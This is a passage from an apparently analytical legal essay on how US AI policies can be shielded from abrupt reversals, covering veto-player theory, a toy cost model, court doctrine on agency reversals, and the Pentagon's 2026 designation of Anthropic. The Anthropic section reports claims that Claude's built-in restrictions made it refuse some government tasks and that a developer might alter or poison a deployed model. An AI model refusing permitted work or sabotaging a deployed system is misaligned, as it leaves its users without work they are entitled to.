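Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is desirable, because he thinks that depends on whether one likes the status quo. He also leaves out cases in which a veto player concedes on one issue in return for a promise on another, because almost any outcome would then be possible. Such trades are hard to ignore in an administration, where a secretary who objects to one reversal may need the president's help with something else.

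### Formal and functional entrenchment

These theories mix legal barriers with political ones, but Levinson and Sachs separate them. Formal entrenchment uses legal rules about how change happens, such as a requirement for a two-thirds vote. Functional entrenchment leaves those rules alone and makes change harder politically. Levinson and Sachs borrow the example of a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It cannot pass an unrepealable ban, but it can replace the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature may still allow bicycles, but it will have to pay for new paths.

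The formal literature describes three general ways a government can bind later decisions. It can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents, as Wisconsin Republicans did in 2011 when they restricted public-sector unions but exempted those that had endorsed the governor. It can change who belongs to the political community, for example through naturalization rules. Or it can give a decision to a body that is likely to protect the policy, such as an independent central bank.

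Formal approval entrenches a policy formally if reversing the policy also requires approval. Otherwise it entrenches the policy at most functionally, because officials who endorsed it may be embarrassed to abandon it. An interagency commitment is mainly functional entrenchment because it creates allies for the policy, but it is also formal to the extent that it requires another agency's consent or a notice period before withdrawal. A documented record is functional entrenchment if readers can only use it to embarrass officials, and part of a formal barrier if a court can strike down a decision that ignores it.

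Levinson and Sachs argue that formal barriers depend on functional ones. They recall James Madison's fear that constitutional rights would be "parchment barriers" unless people with power had reasons to uphold them. An approval requirement protects an AI policy only if somebody is willing and able to resist when the president ignores the requirement.

### When entrenchment is worth having

None of these theories shows whether entrenching a particular policy is a good idea. A small illustrative model helps with that question. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of the works above.

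A policy is right with probability p. Compared with reversing it, keeping it gains V if it is right and costs L if it is wrong. A procedure lowers the chance of reversal by g for right policies and by b for wrong ones. The expected net gain from the procedure is

pVg − (1 − p)Lb.

Let V and L both be 10, and let g and b both be 0.3, so the procedure protects right and wrong policies equally. If p is 0.7, the procedure gains 2.1 from the right policies it saves and loses 0.9 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of 1.2. If p is 0.4, it produces a net loss of 0.6. It breaks even when p is 0.5.

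Strengthening the procedure does not help a doubtful policy. If g and b both double to 0.6, the gain doubles from 1.2 to 2.4, but the loss also doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2. Making the procedure more selective does help. If b falls to 0.1 while g stays at 0.3, the same doubtful policy, with a p of 0.4, yields a net gain of 0.6, and the break-even p drops to 0.25.

In the earlier example, requiring a second official's consent was slightly selective, with a g of 0.21 and a b of 0.16. With equal stakes, that requirement is worth having if p is above about 0.43. Requiring officials to give reasons might do better, because an official with a good case for reversal can state it fairly easily, while one acting on a friend's word may struggle. A simple waiting period delays every reversal alike, so it is less selective unless people use the time to find out which ones are mistaken.

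The break-even point also depends on V, the harm from losing a right policy. If V is 100 instead of 10, the procedure that gives all policies equal protection breaks even at a p of about 0.09. Almost any entrenchment looks worthwhile when V is that large, so estimates of V need as much scrutiny as estimates of p.

So far p has stayed fixed, but a policy can become obsolete. For example, a rule that defines dangerous models by the computing power used to train them will miss more of them as developers learn to train such models with less. Suppose that p starts at 0.8 and loses 20% of its value each year, and that the procedure has the same effect every year. In the table, V and L are yearly amounts.

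| Years since adoption | p | Net gain that year, b = 0.3 | Net gain that year, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +1.80 | +2.20 |
| 1 | 0.64 | +0.84 | +1.56 |
| 2 | 0.51 | +0.07 | +1.05 |
| 3 | 0.41 | −0.54 | +0.64 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −1.03 | +0.31 |
| 5 | 0.26 | −1.43 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0.21 | −1.74 | −0.16 |

With the unselective procedure, p falls below the break-even point after three years, and by the end of the sixth row the losses have cancelled the earlier gains. The selective procedure remains useful for twice as long. If the unselective procedure had expired after the third row, its total gain would have been about 2.7. In this model, selectivity and an expiry date therefore matter more than strength, which only magnifies the procedure's gains or losses.

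The 80% figure is a guess, and nobody has measured how quickly AI safety policies go out of date. A sunset clause, which ends a policy on a set date unless someone renews it, also makes private pressure easier, because an opponent only has to persuade the president not to renew the policy rather than to reverse it. One way to avoid this is to let only the policy's special protection expire, so that after three years the policy continues but officials can change it by the ordinary route.

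### Friends of the president and rules that nobody follows

The four theories cover rival parties, opposing interest groups and wayward agencies, but not friends of the decision-maker. When Sacks called Trump in May 2026, no party had lost an election and no agency had departed from its instructions. In Tsebelis's terms, there was still one veto player, and the call changed what that player wanted. Tsebelis's theory takes preferences as given, so it can describe the result of such a call but not its likelihood.

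The protections in these models also work less well against a friend's influence. In de Figueiredo's first model, a group holds back because its rival may take power next and overturn its program. Private advisers who hold no office have no program to lose, so this threat does not restrain them. McCubbins and colleagues rely on a policy's beneficiaries to raise the alarm while there is still time, but on May 21 the officials who supported the order learned of the call too late. They responded quickly afterward, which suggests that a compulsory delay of even a few days might have changed the course of the dispute.

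*Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* concludes that moderately insulating agencies from politicians can bring policy closer to what the majority wants, contrary to the common belief that insulation makes policy less responsive to majorities. Even if elected officials match the majority on average, any one of them will almost always differ from it in one direction or the other. If voters want 5 on some scale and successive presidents want 2 and 8, the presidents' average is right, but each president is off by 3. The same reasoning should apply to a president whose views shift depending on who spoke to them last, though it supports only moderate insulation.

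The models also assume that officials follow the procedures. In De Figueiredo's model, insulated programs last forever by definition, and in Tsebelis's, veto players can always block a change. This assumption can fail badly, as it did when the diffusion rule and the TikTok law went unenforced.

If officials skipped procedures at random, this would only shrink the small model's gains and losses together. But the officials most willing to skip a procedure may also be the ones most likely to make an unjustified reversal. They could then end good policies by simply announcing the change, while careful officials would still follow every step before ending a bad one. If this reduced g to 0.1 and left b at 0.3, a policy with a p of 0.7, which gained 1.2 from the procedure when everyone obeyed it, would instead lose 0.2, so a procedure that binds only conscientious officials can be worse than none.

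## What courts require when an agency changes course

Courts can force unwilling officials to follow procedure if an agency has acted and someone with standing sues. The APA requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," or contrary to law. Since the 1980s, the Supreme Court has turned that vague standard into a fairly specific list of what an agency must explain when it reverses a policy.

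### Six rulings on changes of policy

In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, a rule it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in 1981, reasoning that nearly all carmakers would choose detachable automatic belts and that many passengers would leave them detached. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should review the repeal of a rule as closely as its adoption. All nine justices faulted the department for never considering a rule that required airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly. The department issued a new rule in 1984, and carmakers began phasing in airbags and automatic belts about two years later.

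Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, considered a change of administration a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a rule. The Court moved somewhat in his direction in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television but stopped in 2004, and five justices upheld the change. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency doesn't have to convince a court that its new policy is better than the old one. The agency must show that it knows it is changing course, that the statute permits the new policy, and that there are good reasons for it. It must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old one.

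The Labor Department failed to give that fuller explanation in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 it had treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had built their pay plans around the exemption. In 2011 it reversed itself with almost no explanation, so the Court refused to defer to the new rule. Buzbee concludes in *The Tethered President* from this line of cases that an agency must engage with the facts behind its earlier policy and cannot leave an "unexplained inconsistency." He rejects Neil Gorsuch's claim, made shortly before Gorsuch joined the Supreme Court, that the law lets agencies reverse themselves on a "policy whim."

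*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the ruling most relevant to private influence. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony in the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Ross had also discussed it with Kris Kobach, an outside ally of the president, at the urging of White House adviser Steve Bannon. Five justices concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back to Commerce. The administration dropped the question as a printing deadline approached.

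The Court did not object to Kobach's access. It accepted that officials may arrive with firm preferences, respond to politics, and have reasons they do not state. Ross lost because his explanation did not match what he had done. An official who reverses a policy after a friend's phone call therefore does not violate this ruling, as long as the published reason is also a real one and the evidence supports it.

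A year later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court reviewed the department's decision to end a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The attorney general had called the program unlawful. Five justices agreed that the department could end the program, but they left it in place because officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the work permits and other benefits, or asked how far people had come to rely on the program. The Court also disregarded a memo that a later secretary wrote nine months after the department's decision, because an agency must defend its action with the reasons it gave at the time.

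In *Regents*, the Court also counted the interests of participants' families, employers and communities. Vester writes in *Turning Square Corners* that the Court had never before required an agency to acknowledge reliance by people who benefit only indirectly from a policy. On that reading, an agency repealing an AI testing rule would have to consider the hospitals and banks that had bought models because the government tested them. Other scholars think lower courts have read *Regents* too broadly. Vester quotes Cristina Rodríguez's warning that demanding rigorous explanations can "inhibit policy change" and so obstruct democratic politics. That objection is much weaker when an official reverses a policy after a phone call, with no intervening election.

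In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Court made clear that an agency does not owe this kind of explanation every time it departs from an earlier hint. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to let two companies sell flavored e-cigarette liquids. An appeals court accused it of a "surprise switcheroo" for judging the applications by criteria that seemed to differ from its earlier guidance. According to Wiggin and Dana, a law firm, the justices unanimously faulted the appeals court for reading too much into guidance that was ambiguous and full of caveats. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) explains that the justices sent back the question of whether a separate error by the agency had been harmless.

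Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) also quotes Justice Samuel Alito's statement in the opinion that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion "is not a 'serious reliance interest.'" Companies that trusted Commerce's 2025 promise not to enforce the diffusion rule would probably get little help from this doctrine if a later administration decided to enforce it. AI guidance that officials hedge to keep their options open also gets less protection.

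An agency that reverses a policy must admit the change, give good and genuine reasons, address its earlier findings and any serious reliance on the old policy, and consider less drastic alternatives within the existing policy. It does not have to prove that the old policy failed.

### A testing rule repealed after a phone call

Suppose Congress has authorized the Commerce Department to regulate the testing of frontier models, under a statute that lacks the exemption for export controls. A final rule gives government testers 90 days with each new model before its release. One evening, the chief executive of an AI company calls the commerce secretary. The next morning, the department announces that it has repealed the rule, and a cybersecurity insurer sues.

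The insurer's lawyers would first receive the administrative record, which is supposed to contain everything the department considered. The department compiles it, courts presume it is complete, and it normally leaves out internal deliberations. An undocumented call might not appear in it. The lawyers could request the secretary's calendar, phone logs and emails under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies often take months to answer and may withhold some documents. They could question officials under oath only after making a strong showing of bad faith. Even in the census case, where the lower court had ordered such questioning, the Supreme Court blocked Ross's deposition.

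They might win without any of this. The department had to propose the repeal and take comments, and it did neither. It could not escape review by calling the announcement informal. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding regulation. It would also help them if the record contained no memo on repeal from before the call, because a judge could then infer that the department had decided first and looked for reasons afterward.

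The table sets out the rest of the insurer's case and how a well-advised department could have avoided it.

| What the department must do | What the insurer would argue | What a careful department would write |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the change | The announcement called the repeal a "clarification" | "We adopted this rule last year and now propose to repeal it" |
| Give good reasons | It offered a slogan about innovation | An estimate of what each week of delay costs developers, with its sources |
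| Address earlier findings | The rule found that testers needed 90 days to detect dangerous capabilities | New results showing that testers can now work faster, or an explanation of why the department accepts more risk |
| Address reliance | Developers hired testers, and insurers priced policies on the assumption that testing would continue | A summary of these costs, and a transition period |
| Consider lesser alternatives | It never considered a 30-day window | An analysis of 30- and 60-day windows, and why neither is enough |
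| Give its genuine reason | The secretary acted to please a caller | A note of the call in the public file, with the caller's argument and the department's own assessment |

The department would then take comments, answer the important ones and publish a final repeal, perhaps a year after the call. It would probably win in court, because under *Fox* the judge could not reject the repeal merely because the evidence for testing seemed stronger. The caller would still get the repeal, but opponents would have had a year to argue against it, and writing the analysis of alternatives might have led the department to settle for 30 days instead.

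An agency could make its rule harder to reverse by including detailed findings. A successor would have far more to refute in a rule that reports how many dangerous capabilities testers found in each week of a trial than in one that merely calls testing "prudent." Detailed findings also hinder reversals that lack evidence more than those supported by it.

In the meantime, the secretary could stop enforcing the rule, as Commerce did with the diffusion rule. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Judges may treat a blanket refusal to enforce a rule differently, but litigating that question would take time. The caller could therefore get most of the practical benefit the next day.

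### When nobody can sue

None of these rulings would have helped the supporters of the frontier AI order on May 21, 2026. Courts review an agency's decision under the APA only if it is complete and has legal consequences, and an unsigned draft has none. The Supreme Court put the president outside the APA in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), after Massachusetts lost a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The Court held that the state could not challenge the count under the APA because the secretary's report became final only when the president acted on it, and the president is not an "agency."

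In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, the Court ruled that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It also ruled that judges cannot review how a president uses discretion that a statute grants. A challenger can still sue the agencies that carry out an unlawful presidential order. Such a suit would be of little use if the president revoked an order like the one Trump signed in June, because agencies would stop running a voluntary program that nobody had a right to.

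The challenger must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and a court could remedy. In a recent order, the D.C. Circuit reminded the parties that a challenger's brief must establish standing by a "substantial probability." A company can usually show that a new rule costs it money. A member of the public who fears that an untested model will someday help a hacker will find it much harder to show an injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit by doctors who opposed looser rules for an abortion drug, because they neither prescribed nor used it. Judicial review therefore tends to protect companies from sudden regulation better than it protects the public from sudden deregulation. If an agency repealed an AI testing rule, the best plaintiff might be a cyber insurer, since State Farm was an insurer that stood to pay for injuries airbags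 would have prevented.

An agency can also claim "good cause" to skip public comment. Courts have usually read that exception narrowly, and an agency has a weak case if it created the emergency it cites. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. So a rule of doubtful legality may be easier to repeal quickly than one that officials merely dislike.

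Judges are more cautious when the government invokes national security, as the travel bans of Trump's first term illustrate. Courts blocked the hastily prepared first ban in 2017. The third version followed a worldwide review by several agencies, and the Supreme Court upheld it by 5 votes to 4 in 2018, despite the president's public remarks about Muslims. The government's supporters could say that the litigation had produced a better-considered policy. Its critics thought that officials had built a respectable record to justify a decision the president had already made.

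### How often agencies lose

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research center at New York University's law school, tracked roughly 250 legal challenges to regulatory actions of the first Trump administration. Agencies won fewer than a quarter of them, compared with about 70% under earlier administrations by the usual estimates.

These results don't show that a typical reversal had a three-in-four chance of failing, because opponents choose which policies to challenge and in which courts. Many of the early defeats also involved obvious shortcuts, such as suspending a rule without public comment, and the institute counted it as a loss when an agency withdrew a policy after someone sued. Suppose an administration reverses 100 policies and opponents sue over the 30 with the worst explanations. If the agencies lose 24 of those cases, they lose 80% of the time in court, but 76 of the reversals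 are still in force. An agency that loses may also try again with a better explanation, as long as its party stays in power.

The second Trump administration's win rate depends heavily on which courts one counts. District judges blocked many of its actions in 2025, but the Supreme Court granted most of its emergency requests to lift those orders. Many of these disputes were about firings, grants and deportations, so they are weak evidence of how courts would treat the repeal of a safety rule.

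### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

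The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon had previously given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The officials acted in public and no private caller appears in the account, so this was not a personalized reversal, but it is a good test of what courts do when officials announce a decision before documenting it.

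Hegseth used two statutes to exclude Anthropic. Challenges under the newer one, from 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so the company filed separate lawsuits there and in California on March 9.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She called the government's record "slim." The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post and one day before the formal designation. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reconsider a policy even though its leaders already preferred one outcome. Lin replied that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider.

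The government's reasons also shifted. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim, and government lawyers eventually argued that the company might poison a future update. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also found that the officials had declared less intrusive measures unavailable without discussing any, and that the wrong official had made the required risk assessment. She refused to treat these errors as harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

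Lin also admitted an email from outside the official record. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic had the email because Amodei, its chief executive, had received it. Someone challenging a personalized reversal would rarely have such evidence, because only the official and the person who benefited would have a record of their private conversation. Trump and Hegseth had also expressed their anger at the company publicly. If Hegseth had decided privately and waited six weeks to publish a careful memo, Lin would have had much less evidence of pretext.

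Citing *Dalton*, she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and her ruling did not apply to him directly. But she held that the agencies carrying out his order had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and that a permanent injunction against them was appropriate. She also decided to void the designation. She noted that the D.C. Circuit had left other designations in force while agencies corrected purely procedural mistakes, but Hegseth had also exceeded his authority under the statute.

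Four weeks later the government won *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

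| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on information technology that agencies buy |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
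| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Officials owed it before acting | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. A stubborn supplier fits "any person" who might "manipulate" a product more easily than "an adversary" who might "subvert" a military system. The 2018 law also lets an agency head delay notice for an urgent national security interest. But the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, which does not depend on either definition, and they interpreted some of the same events differently. Lin noted that the refusals at one health agency had come from the commercial version of Claude, that Anthropic had worked to fix them, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the operation that had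 caused concern.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case. It acknowledged that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government has a fair point, because a military cannot easily depend on software that may refuse an order. Lin herself agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but the courts differed over whether it could also label Anthropic a threat.

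Litigation also led the government to narrow its claims. Hegseth's post had barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They eventually conceded that no statute supported the broader ban.

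On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample. Unless the full court does the same here, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under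 the 2018 statute, even though Lin found its designation under the older statute unlawful.

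## Interagency commitments and rules on private contacts

Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had taken a formal step that cost the company business. Nobody had such a claim when Trump declined to sign the frontier AI order in May 2026. In cases like that, only other officials can hold a decision-maker to the usual process. They are in a stronger position if a written rule supports them or the decision needs their agency's consent. They can respond to what a private caller said only if they find out about the call.

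### An agency's duty to follow its own rules

Federal officials must obey their own regulations until they formally change them. Lawyers call this the Accardi doctrine, after the Supreme Court's *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi had asked the Justice Department to suspend his deportation, and a regulation gave the final decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members worked for the Attorney General. According to a later appeals court opinion, *Chevron Oil Co. v. Andrus*, the Attorney General sent the Board's members a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, including Accardi, before the Board ruled.

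The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the Board's decision while the regulation stood, though he was free to change the regulation and take the decision back. Accardi got a new hearing but lost because, even with a written list in evidence, he could not prove that private pressure had changed the result. The judge found that the Board's members had made up their own minds, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding in 1955.

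The doctrine also binds cabinet members. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the dismissal of a diplomat, John Service, because State Department regulations required the Secretary of State to consider the complete file and he had not done so.

The Watergate scandal tested the doctrine against a president. In 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson issued a regulation that created a special prosecutor and barred his removal "except for extraordinary improprieties." When the prosecutor, Archibald Cox, insisted that the White House obey a court order for evidence, President Richard Nixon ordered Cox's dismissal. Richardson resigned rather than carry out the order, and his deputy lost his job for refusing. Robert Bork, who became acting Attorney General, fired Cox on October 20 and revoked the regulation three days later. Within three weeks he issued an almost identical regulation for a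 new prosecutor.

In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Bork had fired Cox illegally because the regulation was still in force that day. Gesell also struck down the regulation's later revocation, calling it "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox. The ruling did not give Cox his job back, as he had not joined the lawsuit and was returning to Harvard. Gesell dismissed the activist Ralph Nader from the case for lack of standing, which left three members of Congress as plaintiffs. A 1997 Supreme Court decision has since made it much harder for legislators to bring such suits.

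The new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, subpoenaed Nixon's tapes. Nixon's lawyers argued that a disagreement between a president and a subordinate was an internal matter for the executive branch. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected that argument because the regulation gave Jaworski the power to contest the president's claims of privilege. The Court noted that the Attorney General could in theory revoke the regulation but had not done so, and that it bound the executive branch until he did. Nixon resigned about two weeks later.

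Nixon's administration had revoked the first regulation in three days, so the text of the second can't fully explain why it survived. The second required the president to obtain the consensus of eight congressional leaders before removing the prosecutor, but the public outcry over Cox's firing and the threat of impeachment that followed probably protected Jaworski more. In Levinson and Sachs's terms, functional entrenchment was supporting a formal barrier. The regulations still mattered, because the first gave Richardson and his deputy a clear reason to refuse to fire Cox, and the second gave Jaworski a basis for going to court.

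### Promises, manuals and memoranda

The Accardi doctrine does not cover informal understandings. Before the Senate confirmed him, Richardson negotiated the terms of Cox's independence with senators, and the plaintiffs argued that those promises also bound Bork. Gesell answered that the commitments "had no legal effect" because Congress had never put them into law. Sacks's reported assent to the May draft was an even weaker commitment, as was the understanding he later described about which models the NSA would review.

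Courts are less consistent about documents that fall between a promise and a regulation. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a tax agent had recorded conversations with a taxpayer without the approval required by the Internal Revenue Service's manual. The U.S. Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor a statute required the agency to have that rule. In *Manual Override*, Gray (2014) found that appeals courts differed over how far to hold the Social Security Administration to its manual for benefit hearings, though none gave the manual the force of law. The D.C. Circuit was stricter in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985), holding that an agency's duty to follow its own rules extends beyond formal regulations if those rules govern the interests of others.

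That last condition excludes most White House procedure. Courts usually let an agency relax rules that exist only for its own convenience, and Kennedy's clearance process for executive orders looks like such a rule. A secret Justice Department opinion also concluded that a president may depart from an executive order without first amending it, according to notes that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse took and made public in 2007.

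An agency can deliberately use the doctrine to bind its successors. Mastrodimos (2023) explains that agencies write deadlines for themselves into regulations to entrench policies across administrations, because citizens can sue when officials miss a deadline. The deadlines also show companies that the agency means to enforce its rules. Most courts have treated such deadlines as mandatory. If a regulation required the Commerce Department to publish its evaluation of each new AI model within 60 days of release, a plaintiff with standing could sue to obtain an overdue evaluation. A later secretary could repeal the regulation but would have to do so openly.

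### Ranking commitments between agencies

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, studied what happens when Congress gives several agencies overlapping jobs. They describe coordination tools ranging from simple consultation to joint rulemaking. They argue that coordination takes time and staff but can make capture harder, because an interest group has to win over more than one agency. The table lists the main tools from easiest to hardest to escape.

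| Commitment | What it requires | Who can withdraw | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The lead agency asks for other agencies' views but may reject them | The lead agency in practice; formally, whoever imposed the duty | Asking and then ignoring the answer; a new order or statute |
| Memorandum of understanding | Whatever the agencies agreed to, such as sharing data or deciding jointly | Any agency that signed | Written notice, under most agreements |
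| Required concurrence | A second agency must consent before the first acts | The president, if an executive order requires it; Congress, if a statute does | A new order; a new statute |
| Joint rule | Two or more agencies issue a regulation together | Each agency, for the part that rests on its own powers | A new rulemaking with reasons |
| Duty set by statute | An agency must do a specific task | Congress | A new statute |

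Memoranda of understanding are sometimes stronger than their place in the table suggests. In the *Massachusetts Fair Share* case, two federal agencies ran a grant program for preventing urban crime. They jointly picked a community group as a finalist, and then the head of one agency rejected it alone. According to LexPlug's *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration*, the court ruled that neither agency could revoke the award by itself, because the memorandum of agreement, a Federal Register notice and the program's manual all called for joint decisions at every critical stage.

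The agreement held because its terms were specific and an outsider with a conditional grant was willing to sue. Many memoranda state that they create no enforceable rights, which weakens an outsider's claim. Agencies can seldom enforce an agreement against each other. A 1979 executive order requires agency heads who serve at the president's pleasure to take such legal disputes to the Attorney General before going to court.

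Joint rules last longer, mainly because rulemaking is slow. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department issued joint standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. The first Trump administration announced in March 2017 that it would reconsider the standards for later model years, and it finished weakening them in the spring of 2020. Both agencies wanted the change throughout, so requiring both to act did not protect the policy, much as Tsebelis's idea of absorption would predict.

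Requiring a second official to agree to a policy reversal is the best defense against one prompted by a single phone call, because the caller has to persuade two people, and the second has an official reason to ask what changed. But a president can replace most officials whose consent is required, even if the requirement is in a statute.

### The government's AI testing center

The center that tests frontier models for the US government has depended on weak commitments since it began. The Commerce Department created it by its own decision, as the AI Safety Institute. A bill to put it into statute cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 but never got a floor vote. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's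 o1 before their release. In November 2024, the institute also started a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to study national security risks.

The developers' agreements are voluntary, and the center cannot compel a company to share a model. But the agreements have lasted through a change of president and two changes to the center's name. Lutnick's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The companies had their own reasons to continue, since testers can find dangerous flaws and a good relationship with the government is useful.

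These agreements supported Commerce's claim in the contest over who would run the reviews. The intelligence agencies had a good counterargument because, as Kahn points out, the center's experts may not have the advanced cyber skills found in parts of the security establishment or access to classified information about the risks. The June order divided the work among Commerce, the NSA and the Treasury, but the president could reassign those roles with a signature.

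Commerce had already begun to share control of the center around April, when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. In October a White House official said three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. The official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

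In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in an account carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former government officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center was struggling. Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, a successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

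Moving the testers closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money, some people told the Associated Press, and a warning about a dangerous model would reach the president more directly. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Neither news report contains evidence that this has happened.

The informal reporting line is a problem whichever side is right, because it gives officials no agreement to withdraw from and no regulation to invoke. If a developer called the White House about an unfavorable evaluation, and an aide then asked the testers to soften it, the testers would have no written rule to cite in refusing. Since the center has stopped publishing, outsiders might never learn that an earlier version existed. A signed agreement between Commerce and the White House could state who may see, delay or change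 a finding. It would not be hard to cancel, but canceling it would at least alert the people who had signed it.

### Private contacts with agencies

An ex parte contact is a private communication with a decision-maker that other interested parties cannot see or answer. Three court decisions set most of the limits on such contacts with agencies.

*Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) concerned federal rules on which films and sports events pay-television channels could show. While the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was writing the rules, its members and staff talked privately with broadcasters, cable companies and other interested parties. The D.C. Circuit objected that there might be one record of the decision for insiders and another for the public. It told officials to refuse such conversations once an agency had proposed a rule, and to add a summary of any that occurred to the public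 file. Later that year another panel of the same court limited the ban mainly to cases where private parties compete for a valuable privilege, such as a license. Many agencies still disclose these contacts as a matter of policy. The FCC generally requires anyone who makes an oral argument about a pending rule to file a memo on it within two business days.

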